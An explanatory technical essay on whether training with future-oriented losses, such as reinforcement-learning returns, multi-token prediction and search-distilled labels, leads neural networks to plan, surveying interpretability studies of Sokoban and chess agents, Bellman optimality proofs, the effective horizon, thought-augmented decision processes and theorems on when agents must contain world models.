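# Does training on future outcomes make an agent plan?

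## What a future-oriented loss is and what counts as planning

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out where it and the alternatives would lead. A chess engine plans when it tries out lines of play before moving, using a procedure that programmers wrote. A neural network instead gets its abilities from a training algorithm, which adjusts the network's numeric weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly its outputs did. In many systems the loss includes future-oriented terms, which depend partly on events that come after the output being scored, such as who won the game or which words appeared later in the text. The question is whether training on such terms produces a network that looks ahead before it acts, or one that has only stored good responses.

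A loss based on future outcomes scores an agent's behaviour, and planning is only one way to produce that behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot works in a warehouse whose layout never changes. Training that favours quick deliveries will favour good turns at every junction, including turns whose benefit comes forty steps later. The robot could reach a low loss by simulating the possible routes and taking the shortest. It could also do so by looking up each turn in a table with one entry per junction, without computing anything about the corridors ahead. Both methods produce the same moves and therefore the same loss, so the loss does not favour either method. Which one the robot learns depends on other things, such as how large the table would have to be and what the network's architecture makes easy to learn.

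### How the future gets into the loss

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives numeric rewards, and learns to collect more of them. What it learns is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training tries to raise the return, the sum of present and later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) omits the discount for simplicity and writes the objective as the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps.

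Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid onto target squares and can never pull them. The agent loses 0.01 for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level. With their discount factor of 0.97, the reward for finishing fifty steps away is worth about 2.2 now. When the agent pushes a box into a corner without a target, it loses almost nothing right away, but it can no longer finish the level and get the 10.

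In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the loss for one episode is $-\sum_t G_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward and $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. After the agent has played the episode, the algorithm adds up the rewards and makes each action more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. Bush and colleagues used a more elaborate method of this kind, in which the network also estimates the future return. That estimate predicts a single total and need not include any of the steps that lead to it.

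Language models offer a different opening for the future. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the standard training task is to predict each token from those before it. Multi-token prediction adds targets further along. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, gives a loss that amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_t^{(0)}(x_{t+1}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_t \log p_t^{(k)}(x_{t+k+1})$$

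The left-hand sum is ordinary next-token prediction. In the other sum, $K$ extra output heads each predict a token further ahead, and $\lambda$ sets how much their errors count. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) uses one shared trunk to process the text so far and feed several independent heads. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train networks of this type and then generate text with the next-token head alone. The extra terms can then affect the output only by changing the trunk during training. Training with multi-token prediction is common, and Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. It is attractive partly because the extra heads can speed up generation by drafting several tokens that the model then checks.

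These terms come closer than the return to requiring foresight, because a head cannot predict a later token well unless the trunk carries some information about it. But they don't require planning, since the trunk could encode a good prediction of the token four places ahead without the next-token head using it.

The future can also hide in the training label. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, runs a tree search before each move: it explores many continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the loss for its network as

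$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term compares the network's forecast $v$ with the final result $z$, which works like an undiscounted return. The last term only discourages large weights. The middle term compares the network's probabilities for the current move, $\mathbf{p}$, with the search's probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. AlphaZero, the successor program, has a loss of the same form, and *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes how it computes $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ from the number of times the search visited each move. The middle term concerns a single move, but its target may depend on hundreds of simulated positions.

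Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) isolate this case in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained one of their networks to reproduce the engine's choice $a^{\mathrm{SF}}$ on a board $s$, with the loss $-\log P_\theta(a^{\mathrm{SF}}(s) \mid s)$. No term in this loss refers to a later time. It is future-oriented only in the extended sense that the label depends on moves Stockfish considered, which may never be played.

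### Stored responses, lookahead and planning

A reactive policy picks its action from stored responses, without computing consequences at that moment. These responses can be general patterns as well as entries in a literal table. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.33% of the starting boards appear in their training data, so it cannot be reciting boards it has seen. They conclude that a large network can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's evaluation. They base this on how well the outputs match, which doesn't show what steps the network takes to produce them. It may use a large stock of general patterns. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network might learn to play purely from its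 shape on the board. A policy made of thousands of such patterns would be reactive and could still be very strong.

"World model" is a loose term. Zhu uses it for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. For questions about planning, it is more useful to limit the term to representations that can be used to predict the results of actions. An agent can have such a model without consulting it, much as a commuter who could draw the street map still walks to the station by habit.

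Lookahead means computing a representation of future steps and using it to choose the present one. Planning is lookahead that also evaluates possible courses of action by their predicted results. In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues' paper, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, then mates with a rook. A network looks ahead if it works out this one line and moves the knight because the line ends in mate. If it also works out where another move would lead and prefers the knight move on that basis, it plans. Jenner and colleagues use the word "search" only for comparing lines, and say they did not test for it.

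Other papers define planning differently, which makes their headline claims hard to compare. Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Huang and colleagues define planning as anticipating future steps and computing a global solution before producing any output. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, using the example of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model that improvises writes the second line word by word and finds a rhyme when it reaches the end, whereas one that plans chooses "rabbit" beforehand and writes the line to lead to it. This criterion tests for lookahead but does not require the model to weigh "rabbit" against alternatives such as "habit", so a positive result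 supports a weaker claim than the word "planning" suggests.

### Built-in planning and learned planning

Some agents plan because their designers programmed them to. AlphaZero combines the known rules of a game with a hand-written tree search. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, runs the same kind of search inside a learned model of the environment. Agents based on active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience, score possible courses of action by their expected free energy, which combines how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones with how much uncertainty the actions would remove. Reading the source code is enough to tell whether such agents plan. Programmers can also add one step of lookahead with a little code around a network. For example, one of Ruoss and colleagues' chess policies tries every legal move, uses the network to rate each resulting position, and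 picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

The question concerns planning that a network learns without anyone building it in. To study this in a system with a built-in planner, researchers remove the planner and examine what remains. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero reached a rating of 2470 with 400 search simulations per move, and its policy network alone reached 1777. On their puzzles, AlphaZero solved 95.6% with search and 56.1% with the policy network alone. Search adds a great deal, but the size of the gap doesn't show how the network picks its moves without it. The network might be matching patterns or running a shallower search of its own.

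The label "model-free" describes a training method that gives the agent no world model or planner. A network with enough capacity may still learn to predict consequences, because doing so raises the return. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) asked whether an agent without an explicit model could count as planning, and found that its agent solved considerably more Sokoban levels when it had extra time before committing to a strategy. Bush and colleagues later examined the internals of an agent with the same architecture. Conversely, some methods use a world model only during training, to generate practice for the policy, and the finished policy may then act without consulting any model.

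### Four marks of planning

An investigator can check for four signs of planning: the network represents future steps, it compares alternatives, the result changes the action, and the action adapts when consequences change. A network that represents future steps and acts on them has lookahead, and planning also requires it to compare alternatives. The practical benefit is adaptation, which a stored response lacks. Proofs and training experiments can show when these signs should appear, but finding them in a particular network takes probes, interventions or behavioural tests.

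The usual evidence that a network *represents future steps* comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the network's internal activations. Bush and colleagues used probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square of the Sokoban board, and from which side. Because a probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, they also trained comparison probes on the raw board. Jenner and colleagues ran their comparison probes on a copy of the chess network with random weights. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) still distrust probes, partly because a probe can find information that the network never uses. They instead measure how much information compressed summaries of the network's states before it writes contain about its later states. They say this supports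 comparisons between settings but does not directly measure planning.

It is harder to show that a network *compares alternatives*. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that a chess network considers several move sequences. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues find that language models retain information about correct continuations they did not write. But a network that is merely unsure between two answers will also contain information about both. Better evidence would show that the network rejects a candidate because of its predicted result. Bush and colleagues come close to showing this. They decode the Sokoban agent's intended route at successive moments and see it drop an attractive but blocked path for a longer one, though they present those cases as suggestive examples.

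Testing whether *the result changes the action* requires a causal intervention: the researcher alters the activations that seem to encode the future and checks whether behaviour shifts as predicted. In a strict version of this test, Nainani and colleagues require that suppressing the representation of a later word changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. They discard cases where the intervention only produces gibberish, since damage to the network would look the same. A probe cannot replace this test, because a network may look ahead without the result affecting its action. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors override the lookahead.

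An experimenter can tell from behaviour alone whether *the action adapts when consequences change*, by blocking a path or moving a reward, giving the agent no further training, and watching whether it responds correctly. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test on Sokoban levels in which walls appear and disappear, and could follow the plan decoded from inside the agent as well as its moves. When only the moves are visible, a pass is ambiguous, because an agent that met many wall layouts in training may have stored a good response that also suits the new one. The test then separates planning from reaction only if the change lies outside what the stored responses cover.

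## Proofs that a far-sighted objective can be met without planning

For a large class of problems, a policy made only of stored responses can achieve the highest possible return, however late most of that return arrives. The proof, a standard part of reinforcement learning theory, concerns the *Markov decision process*, a model of a task in which an agent in one of a set of states picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows its state gains nothing from remembering how it got there. The simplest version of the result assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can always see its current state.

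### The Bellman equation

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from $s$. The textbook page *Value of an Optimal Policy* relates them as follows:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that move. This is the Bellman optimality equation. The term $\gamma V^*(s')$ accounts for everything after the move, because the value of the next state already sums up the best that can follow from it.

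A task with $N$ states gives $N$ equations in $N$ unknowns, one equation per state. They have exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, because substituting two different guesses for $V^*$ into the right-hand side gives two sets of values that differ by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the guesses did. Repeating the substitution therefore brings every starting guess to the same answer. This procedure, called value iteration, is also a practical way to compute the solution.

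An optimal policy then picks the action with the highest value in each state:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

This rule uses only the current state, so it can be stored as a table with one action per state. No policy can earn more, even one that remembers the past or simulates the future, because taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns at most $Q^*(s,a)$, and the table lists the action with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ for each state. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the table needs an entry for each combination of state and step number, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain.

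The result holds for every discount factor below 1. Even if an objective gives almost full weight to rewards a thousand steps away, a lookup table will still be optimal, so a far-sighted objective does not by itself force an agent to plan. It doesn't rule out planning either, since a planner that picks the same actions is also optimal.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts in state A. Going Left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going Right gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B, where the agent receives 10 and the episode ends. With discount factor $\gamma$, Left is worth 1 and Right is worth $0 + \gamma \times 10$. Left is best at $\gamma = 0$, where Right is worth nothing, but Right is worth 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The two are equal at $\gamma = 0.1$, and above that the optimal table contains the entry "A: Right".

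A simple learning algorithm can fill in this table without a model of the task. It keeps an estimate for each state and action, and after each step it replaces the old estimate with the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate for the next state. The first time the agent reaches B, it records 10 there. The next time it goes Right from A, it gets no reward but reaches B, where the estimate is 10, so it records $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Once it has also tried Left and recorded 1, it will choose Right.

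The trained agent can pursue future reward without computing what will happen. Training carried the value of the prize back from B to A, so at A the agent just looks up the result. *Optimal Value Functions*, a set of notes that follows Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, states that the action-value function "effectively caches the results of all one-step-ahead searches". The agent cannot work out from the stored 9 that Right leads to B or that the prize there is 10. It doesn't need the number either, since an engineer could delete all the values, leave only "A: Right", and get the same behaviour. If someone cut the prize at B to 0.5, a planner that learned of the change would go Left at once, because Right would now be worth 0.45, whereas the trained agent would keep going Right until more training corrected its table.

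Moving the prize further away changes little. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a prize of 10 that is 21 steps away is still worth more than 1. The table then needs an entry for each state along the route, but the entry for A remains the same single word.

### The effective horizon

A learner may not be able to find an optimal table even if one exists. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, an agent may have to try nearly all $A^T$ sequences, where $A$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of steps. Yet many algorithms that explore more or less at random do learn games with long episodes. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) investigates why, using 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of procedurally generated games, and 33 small gridworlds. Most were shortened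 versions lasting between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers listed every state of every task, so they could calculate the optimal policies exactly.

They also calculated the value of each action under a random policy, which is the average return from taking that action once and then choosing every later action at random. In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent that always takes the action with the highest such value behaves optimally. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

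The A/B task has the property, because the agent receives a reward of 10 at B whatever it does. If B instead offered two actions, with rewards of 10 and −20, an agent acting at random there would receive −5 on average. The random policy's value for Right would then be $0.9 \times (-5) = -4.5$, and a greedy agent would wrongly go Left. One round of value iteration fixes this by replacing the average at B with the reward for the better action, which brings the value of Right back to 9. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all of their tasks need very few such rounds.

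They turned this into a measure of difficulty using a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy. At each step of the task the algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions, completes each one $m$ times with random moves, and averages the returns. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. The whole procedure takes $T^2 A^k m$ steps of experience. If $m_k$ is the smallest number of random completions that gives at least an even chance of ending with an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

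$$H = \min_k \,\bigl(k + \log_A m_k\bigr)$$

and the cost of learning is $T^2 A^H$. (Other authors use "effective horizon" for $1/(1-\gamma)$, a rough measure of how many steps the discount factor lets count.) In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, $H$ is at most 10.2. PPO solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, where the worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the estimate based on $H$ had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, against 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

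The effective horizon depends little on how long the agent waits for its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues compare a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correct action with a version that withholds all the rewards until the end. The effective horizon is equally short in both, because a correct first action raises the average total reward even if the agent acts randomly from then on. A learner can therefore credit that action correctly without working out what should follow it.

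The pattern also holds when the environment is random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same tasks with a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values achieves at least 95% of the best possible return, and a few rounds of value iteration are enough in many others.

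The effective horizon measures how hard an optimal policy is to learn, not what the trained agent computes. Its definition includes a search over action sequences, but the learner does that search during training, by playing the sequences out. In a deterministic task with a fixed start, Greedy Over Random Policy produces only a list of $T$ actions, which an agent could follow without observing the state. PPO's network might do something much more elaborate in the same task, but its success there is weak evidence of planning, because a learner can often find the right actions by scoring random play.

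### Decision processes with thoughts

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning encourages them to do so. This seems hard to reconcile with a proof that a table could have produced the answer. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask why such training would ever favour thinking, which earns no reward and changes nothing outside the agent.

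Their thought Markov decision process adds a set of thought states, written $\tau$, and a set of thought actions. The policy takes both the environment state $s$ and the thought state $\tau$ as input, and at each step it selects either an ordinary action or a thought action. An ordinary action changes $s$ and may give a reward, but leaves $\tau$ unchanged. A thought action changes only $\tau$ and gives no reward. Each thought state therefore selects a sub-policy, a set of responses that the agent follows until its thought state changes.

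A thought in this model need not involve prediction. It could be a planning step, or it could work like a note to oneself that triggers a habit. Hanna and Corrado state that their account contains no forward prediction or search.

The proofs assume that each thought leads to one definite thought state, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can reach some positive reward from anywhere. They rule out negative rewards because an agent facing a penalty could think forever to put it off. Each thought takes one time step, with the same discount as any other action.

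Under these assumptions an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Suppose that one did, thinking $k$ times in state $s$ before acting from some later thought state $\tilde\tau$. Its value before thinking would be

$$v(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s,\tilde\tau)$$

because the same rewards arrive $k$ steps late. An improved policy could copy the behaviour it would have followed from $\tilde\tau$ directly into $\tau$ and collect those rewards sooner. So the original policy was not optimal. In effect, whatever conclusion the agent would reach by thinking, a large enough table can store.

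The proof only covers thinking that uses up time steps. The model puts no penalty on computation inside the network between seeing a state and choosing an action, so a network that plans internally, as Bush and colleagues report for their Sokoban agent, could also be optimal.

The proof also needs the discount factor $\gamma$ to be below 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma = 1$. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, a model then gets the same reward for answering correctly after ten tokens or ten thousand, as long as it stays within the length limit. An optimal policy that answers immediately still exists in principle, but policies that think first can also be optimal.

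### How training picks up thoughts and drops them

Thinking can still be useful on the way to an optimal policy. Many reinforcement learning algorithms resemble policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's value in every state and switching each state to the action that looks best given those values. In the switching step, an ordinary action is worth its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, while a thought leading from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is worth $\gamma v(s,\tau')$.

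Hanna and Corrado prove that if a policy improvement step replaces an ordinary action with a thought, then $v(s,\tau') > v(s,\tau)$. The thought is worth $\gamma v(s,\tau')$, and it must beat every ordinary action, including the one the policy already takes, which is worth $v(s,\tau)$. Therefore $v(s,\tau) < \gamma v(s,\tau') < v(s,\tau')$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the sub-policy that the thought leads to has to be at least 11% better to make up for the delay. Policy improvement therefore selects a thought only when it leads to a better sub-policy that the agent already has, so thinking won't appear if all the sub-policies are equally bad.

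The example is a corridor of ten states with the goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. In $\tau_0$ it always walks left, away from the goal, and in $\tau_1$ it always walks right. The discount factor is 0.9.

After one iteration, the agent in $\tau_0$ has learned to switch to $\tau_1$ and then walk to the goal. Walking right while still in $\tau_0$ would not have helped, because the old policy would have turned it back at the next step. After four iterations, the agent walks straight to the goal from nearby states but still thinks first when it is far away. Direct walking spreads backwards from the goal because it helps in a given state only once the agent no longer needs to think in the next one. By the tenth iteration, the agent walks right from every state without thinking. Thinking let the agent use a good set of responses early, and further training copied those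 responses to $\tau_0$.

Thoughts can also make learning from samples easier, which connects this work to the effective horizon. Suppose the agent's current sub-policy has at least a 1% chance of reaching the goal, another sub-policy has at least a 20% chance, and the agent has a 10% chance of taking the thought that switches to that sub-policy. The agent then has at least a $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$ chance of reaching the goal through the thought. Because this lower bound is above 1%, Hanna and Corrado's result for deterministic goal-reaching tasks implies that the thought lowers the upper bound on the effective horizon. How much this helps depends on what the agent could do before training.

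### Tests on language models and in a gridworld

Language models already have many abilities when reinforcement learning begins, so they are a natural place to look for better sub-policies that a thought could reach. In Hanna and Corrado's mapping, the thought state is the text a model has written that won't count as part of its answer.

Eleven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, were tested on 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers. In one condition, the model had to give the answer straight after the equals sign. In the other, the prompt also included the running totals up to the last addition. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, these were 8599, 13536 and 20018, which left only 20018 + 6850 to add. Every model was more accurate with the running totals, with scores ranging from 28.5% to 96.1%, compared with 0% to 7.2% without them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from about 5% to 96%.

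This establishes the precondition for thinking, that a model is more likely to succeed when its context contains the right intermediate text. It doesn't show that the models would produce that text themselves. The researchers wrote the working, every partial sum was correct, and the remaining problem was much easier than the original. They also did no reinforcement learning in this experiment. They predict that it would strengthen thinking, and this is supported by models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers rewarded correct answers in training.

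Hanna and Corrado ran the training in a toy domain, a 5-by-5 grid. Besides moving, the agent could output the symbols A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained a small transformer to imitate a player that repeatedly either output A and walked to the bottom right corner, or output B and walked to the top left. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the transformer a new task, with a reward of 1 for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left.

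The pretrained agent learned much faster when it could output the symbols. At first about 30% of its actions were thoughts, and this settled at roughly 15%, or two thoughts in a 14-step episode. The researchers watched a trained agent output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, with or without the symbols.

A pretrained agent that could not output the symbols still eventually began to learn. Moving down two or three times in a row also made it likely to continue to the bottom right corner, so ordinary moves served the same function as thoughts. The experiment illustrates how thinking can be useful without lookahead. Outputting A triggered a stored routine, and nothing in the experiment indicates that the agent predicted where the routine would take it.

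The agent was also still thinking when training ended, although the optimal policy for this task never thinks. Policy iteration reached that optimum in the corridor example because it computed every value exactly and could change every entry in the table.

### When capacity, data or training time is short

Both proofs assume a policy that can store a separate answer for every state and an optimiser that gets every answer right. No language model comes close to this, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. Sokoban also has far too many positions to list. A network with limited capacity has to produce most of its answers from something more compact than a table, and computing the consequences of actions is one possibility.

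In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) prove that for any limit on how many steps a policy may run before choosing an action, some decision process has an optimal policy that needs more steps, and every policy within the limit does arbitrarily worse. They represent a policy as a program with a maximum length, which rules out an ever-growing table. The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorems of computer science, which show that some problems can be solved with more running time but not with less. The result doesn't contradict the Bellman argument, because the optimal table still exists mathematically, but the agent has no room to store it and no time to compute its entries.

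Ghugare and colleagues present this partly as a reply to Hanna and Corrado, who argue that thinking helps by activating abilities from earlier training. The new theorem shows that extra computation is valuable even for an agent with no earlier training and only one task. Hanna and Corrado left open whether limited capacity would make thinking more useful. The two papers study somewhat different things, since Ghugare and colleagues consider computation inside the policy, which causes no delay in the environment.

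Their experiments use a network that applies the same block of weights repeatedly before it acts, so the researchers can add computation without adding parameters. On the harder box-moving and manipulation tasks, going from one repetition to ten improved performance up to tenfold. They also tested the network on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips its neighbours and the goal is to reach a target pattern. On a 4-by-5 board with more than a million patterns, the network with ten repetitions solved 72.3% of the training puzzles. A standard feedforward network of similar size solved 1.6%, and a deep residual network with several times as many parameters solved 0.3%. All three had the same training objective, so the difference came from what the architectures could readily compute.

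An agent that uses more computation isn't necessarily planning. In Lights Out, the order of the presses doesn't matter and pressing a switch twice cancels out, so a solver can find the right set of presses by linear algebra without imagining any sequence of moves. Ghugare and colleagues did not inspect their networks to find out which method the networks had learned. Repetition alone was also not enough, since the benefits largely disappeared when they repeated an ordinary residual block instead of their gated one.

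Language models give a rough idea of how much written reasoning a limited network can do without. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, consider a fixed, finite set of policies, as opposed to every policy that could exist. If $p$ is a policy's chance of answering correctly and $L$ is the average length of its successful attempts, its discounted return when $\gamma$ is close to 1 is approximately

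$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)$$

Length matters only between equally accurate policies, so the best policy is the shortest of the most accurate ones *in the set*. If no policy in the set can answer accurately without reasoning, the best one will reason.

When Ayoub and colleagues trained models with a discount on reasoning tokens, the average response on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shrank by 22% for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% for Llama 3 8B, while accuracy stayed practically the same. Most of the text remained, but this partly reflects how they chose the discount, since they kept only settings that preserved accuracy during training. More informative evidence comes from a separate series of runs with a smaller model, where stronger discounting kept shortening responses and could reduce accuracy, so at least some of the remaining reasoning was needed to answer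 correctly.

A shortage of data creates a different problem, because a table has no useful entry for a state that never came up in training. Ghugare and colleagues prove that a policy with too little computation can match the optimal policy on every training task, and so be indistinguishable from it by training return, yet fail badly on infinitely many longer tasks. In their experiments, the repeated network generally did better than the alternatives on unseen tasks that needed more steps than any in training. They also trained a network with five repetitions on experience gathered by a network with only one, and it performed far better than the network that had gathered the data. The experience already contained most of the information needed for a good policy, but the weaker network could not use it. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the effective horizon does not cover this kind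 of generalisation.

Varied goals can further increase the storage needed, because the optimal table for one reward can be useless for another. A separate theorem gives conditions under which an agent that handles enough different goals must contain a world model.

If training stops early, the agent's behavior depends on its initial policy. In Hanna and Corrado's corridor, an agent stopped after one iteration thinks before it walks, while one stopped after four thinks only when the goal is far away. An agent that began without the good sub-policy would have gained nothing by thinking at either point.

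## Proofs about which agents must contain a world model

An agent with a single fixed reward needs only a table with one action per state, but an agent that pursues many different goals needs to know much more about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that when such an agent does well enough on goals with several steps, an observer can work out from its choices alone how its environment behaves. The proof does not depend on the agent's architecture or training.

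### Agents that take goals as input

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. It receives a goal instead of a reward, and its policy maps the goal and the history to an action.

The simplest goals specify states to reach, either at the next step or eventually. These can be chained, so that the agent must reach one target before the next, and a goal can also offer a choice between chains. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, written $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

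The agent doesn't have to be perfect. A failure rate of $\delta$ means that its chance of achieving any goal of depth $n$ or less is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, each with bounded error. An agent contains a world model, in their sense, if its policy alone determines these estimates.

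### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose an observer wants to know the probability $P$ that pulling a lever opens a door. The observer asks the agent to press either a red or a green button and then pull the lever ten times. The agent succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it presses green and the door opens more than $k$ times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome.

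If $P = 0.3$, the chances are as follows:

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Best first press | Presses allowed at $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | green | green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | green | either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | red | either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | red | red |

An optimal agent switches from green to red at $k = 3$, so the observer estimates $P$ as 3/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may switch anywhere from $k = 2$ to $k = 4$, so the estimate falls between 0.2 and 0.4. In both cases the observer needs to see only the first press for each value of $k$, not whether the agent pulls the lever.

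The method works because the agent has no deadline and can always get back to the lever. The journey back therefore doesn't affect the best possible chance of success, which depends only on the door. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, and an optimal agent switches at the median of that distribution, which is close to the number of pulls times $P$. The observer can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

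### How accurate the model must be

Each pull adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the lever and pulling it and one for the outcome. The button press adds one more, so ten pulls make a goal of depth 21. In terms of depth, Theorem 1 states that the error of the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, the error limit is about 0.71 at $n = 2$ and $\delta = 0$, which is uninformative because any guess between 0 and 1 would be within 0.5 of the truth. At $n = 51$, which allows 25 pulls, the limit falls to 0.10. Raising the failure rate to 0.5 increases it only to 0.14. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal $P$ to within 0.10 if it did so for goals of depth 501.

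The bound is weaker for rare events. For $P = 0.01$, an optimal agent's estimate at depth 51 may be off by 0.02, twice the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or high failure rates need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

### Agents optimal only for immediate outcomes

Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal for every goal they must achieve right after their first action. Even someone who sees such an agent's whole policy can't use it to bound any transition probability.

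To choose well, this agent only needs to know which action has the best chance of reaching the target. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whether the door always opens, never opens or opens half the time. Any policy is then compatible with every possible value of $P$. The agent's choice shows that the lever it picks is at least as likely to open the door as any other lever, but not how likely the door is to open. The theorem shows that the agent could do equally well without a world model, though it may still have one.

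Together, the theorems show that the horizon matters when an agent must handle many goals, although it did not for a single reward. An agent needs a world model to do well on all multi-step goals, but not to handle all one-step goals.

### Why the goals must be varied as well as long

A long horizon alone doesn't guarantee that an agent contains a world model. In the earlier example, an agent at A could go Left for a reward of 1 or Right towards a prize of 10 at B. Suppose that Right now reaches B with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, Right is worth $9p$, so the optimal table contains "A: Right" whenever $p$ is above about 0.11. An observer who sees that entry and knows the rewards learns only that $p$ is at least that high. To measure $p$, the observer would have to vary the reward for Left and see where the agent switches, which amounts to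 giving the agent more goals. An agent trained on one reward has no input for a new goal, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is of this kind, so evidence that it plans has to come from inside the network.

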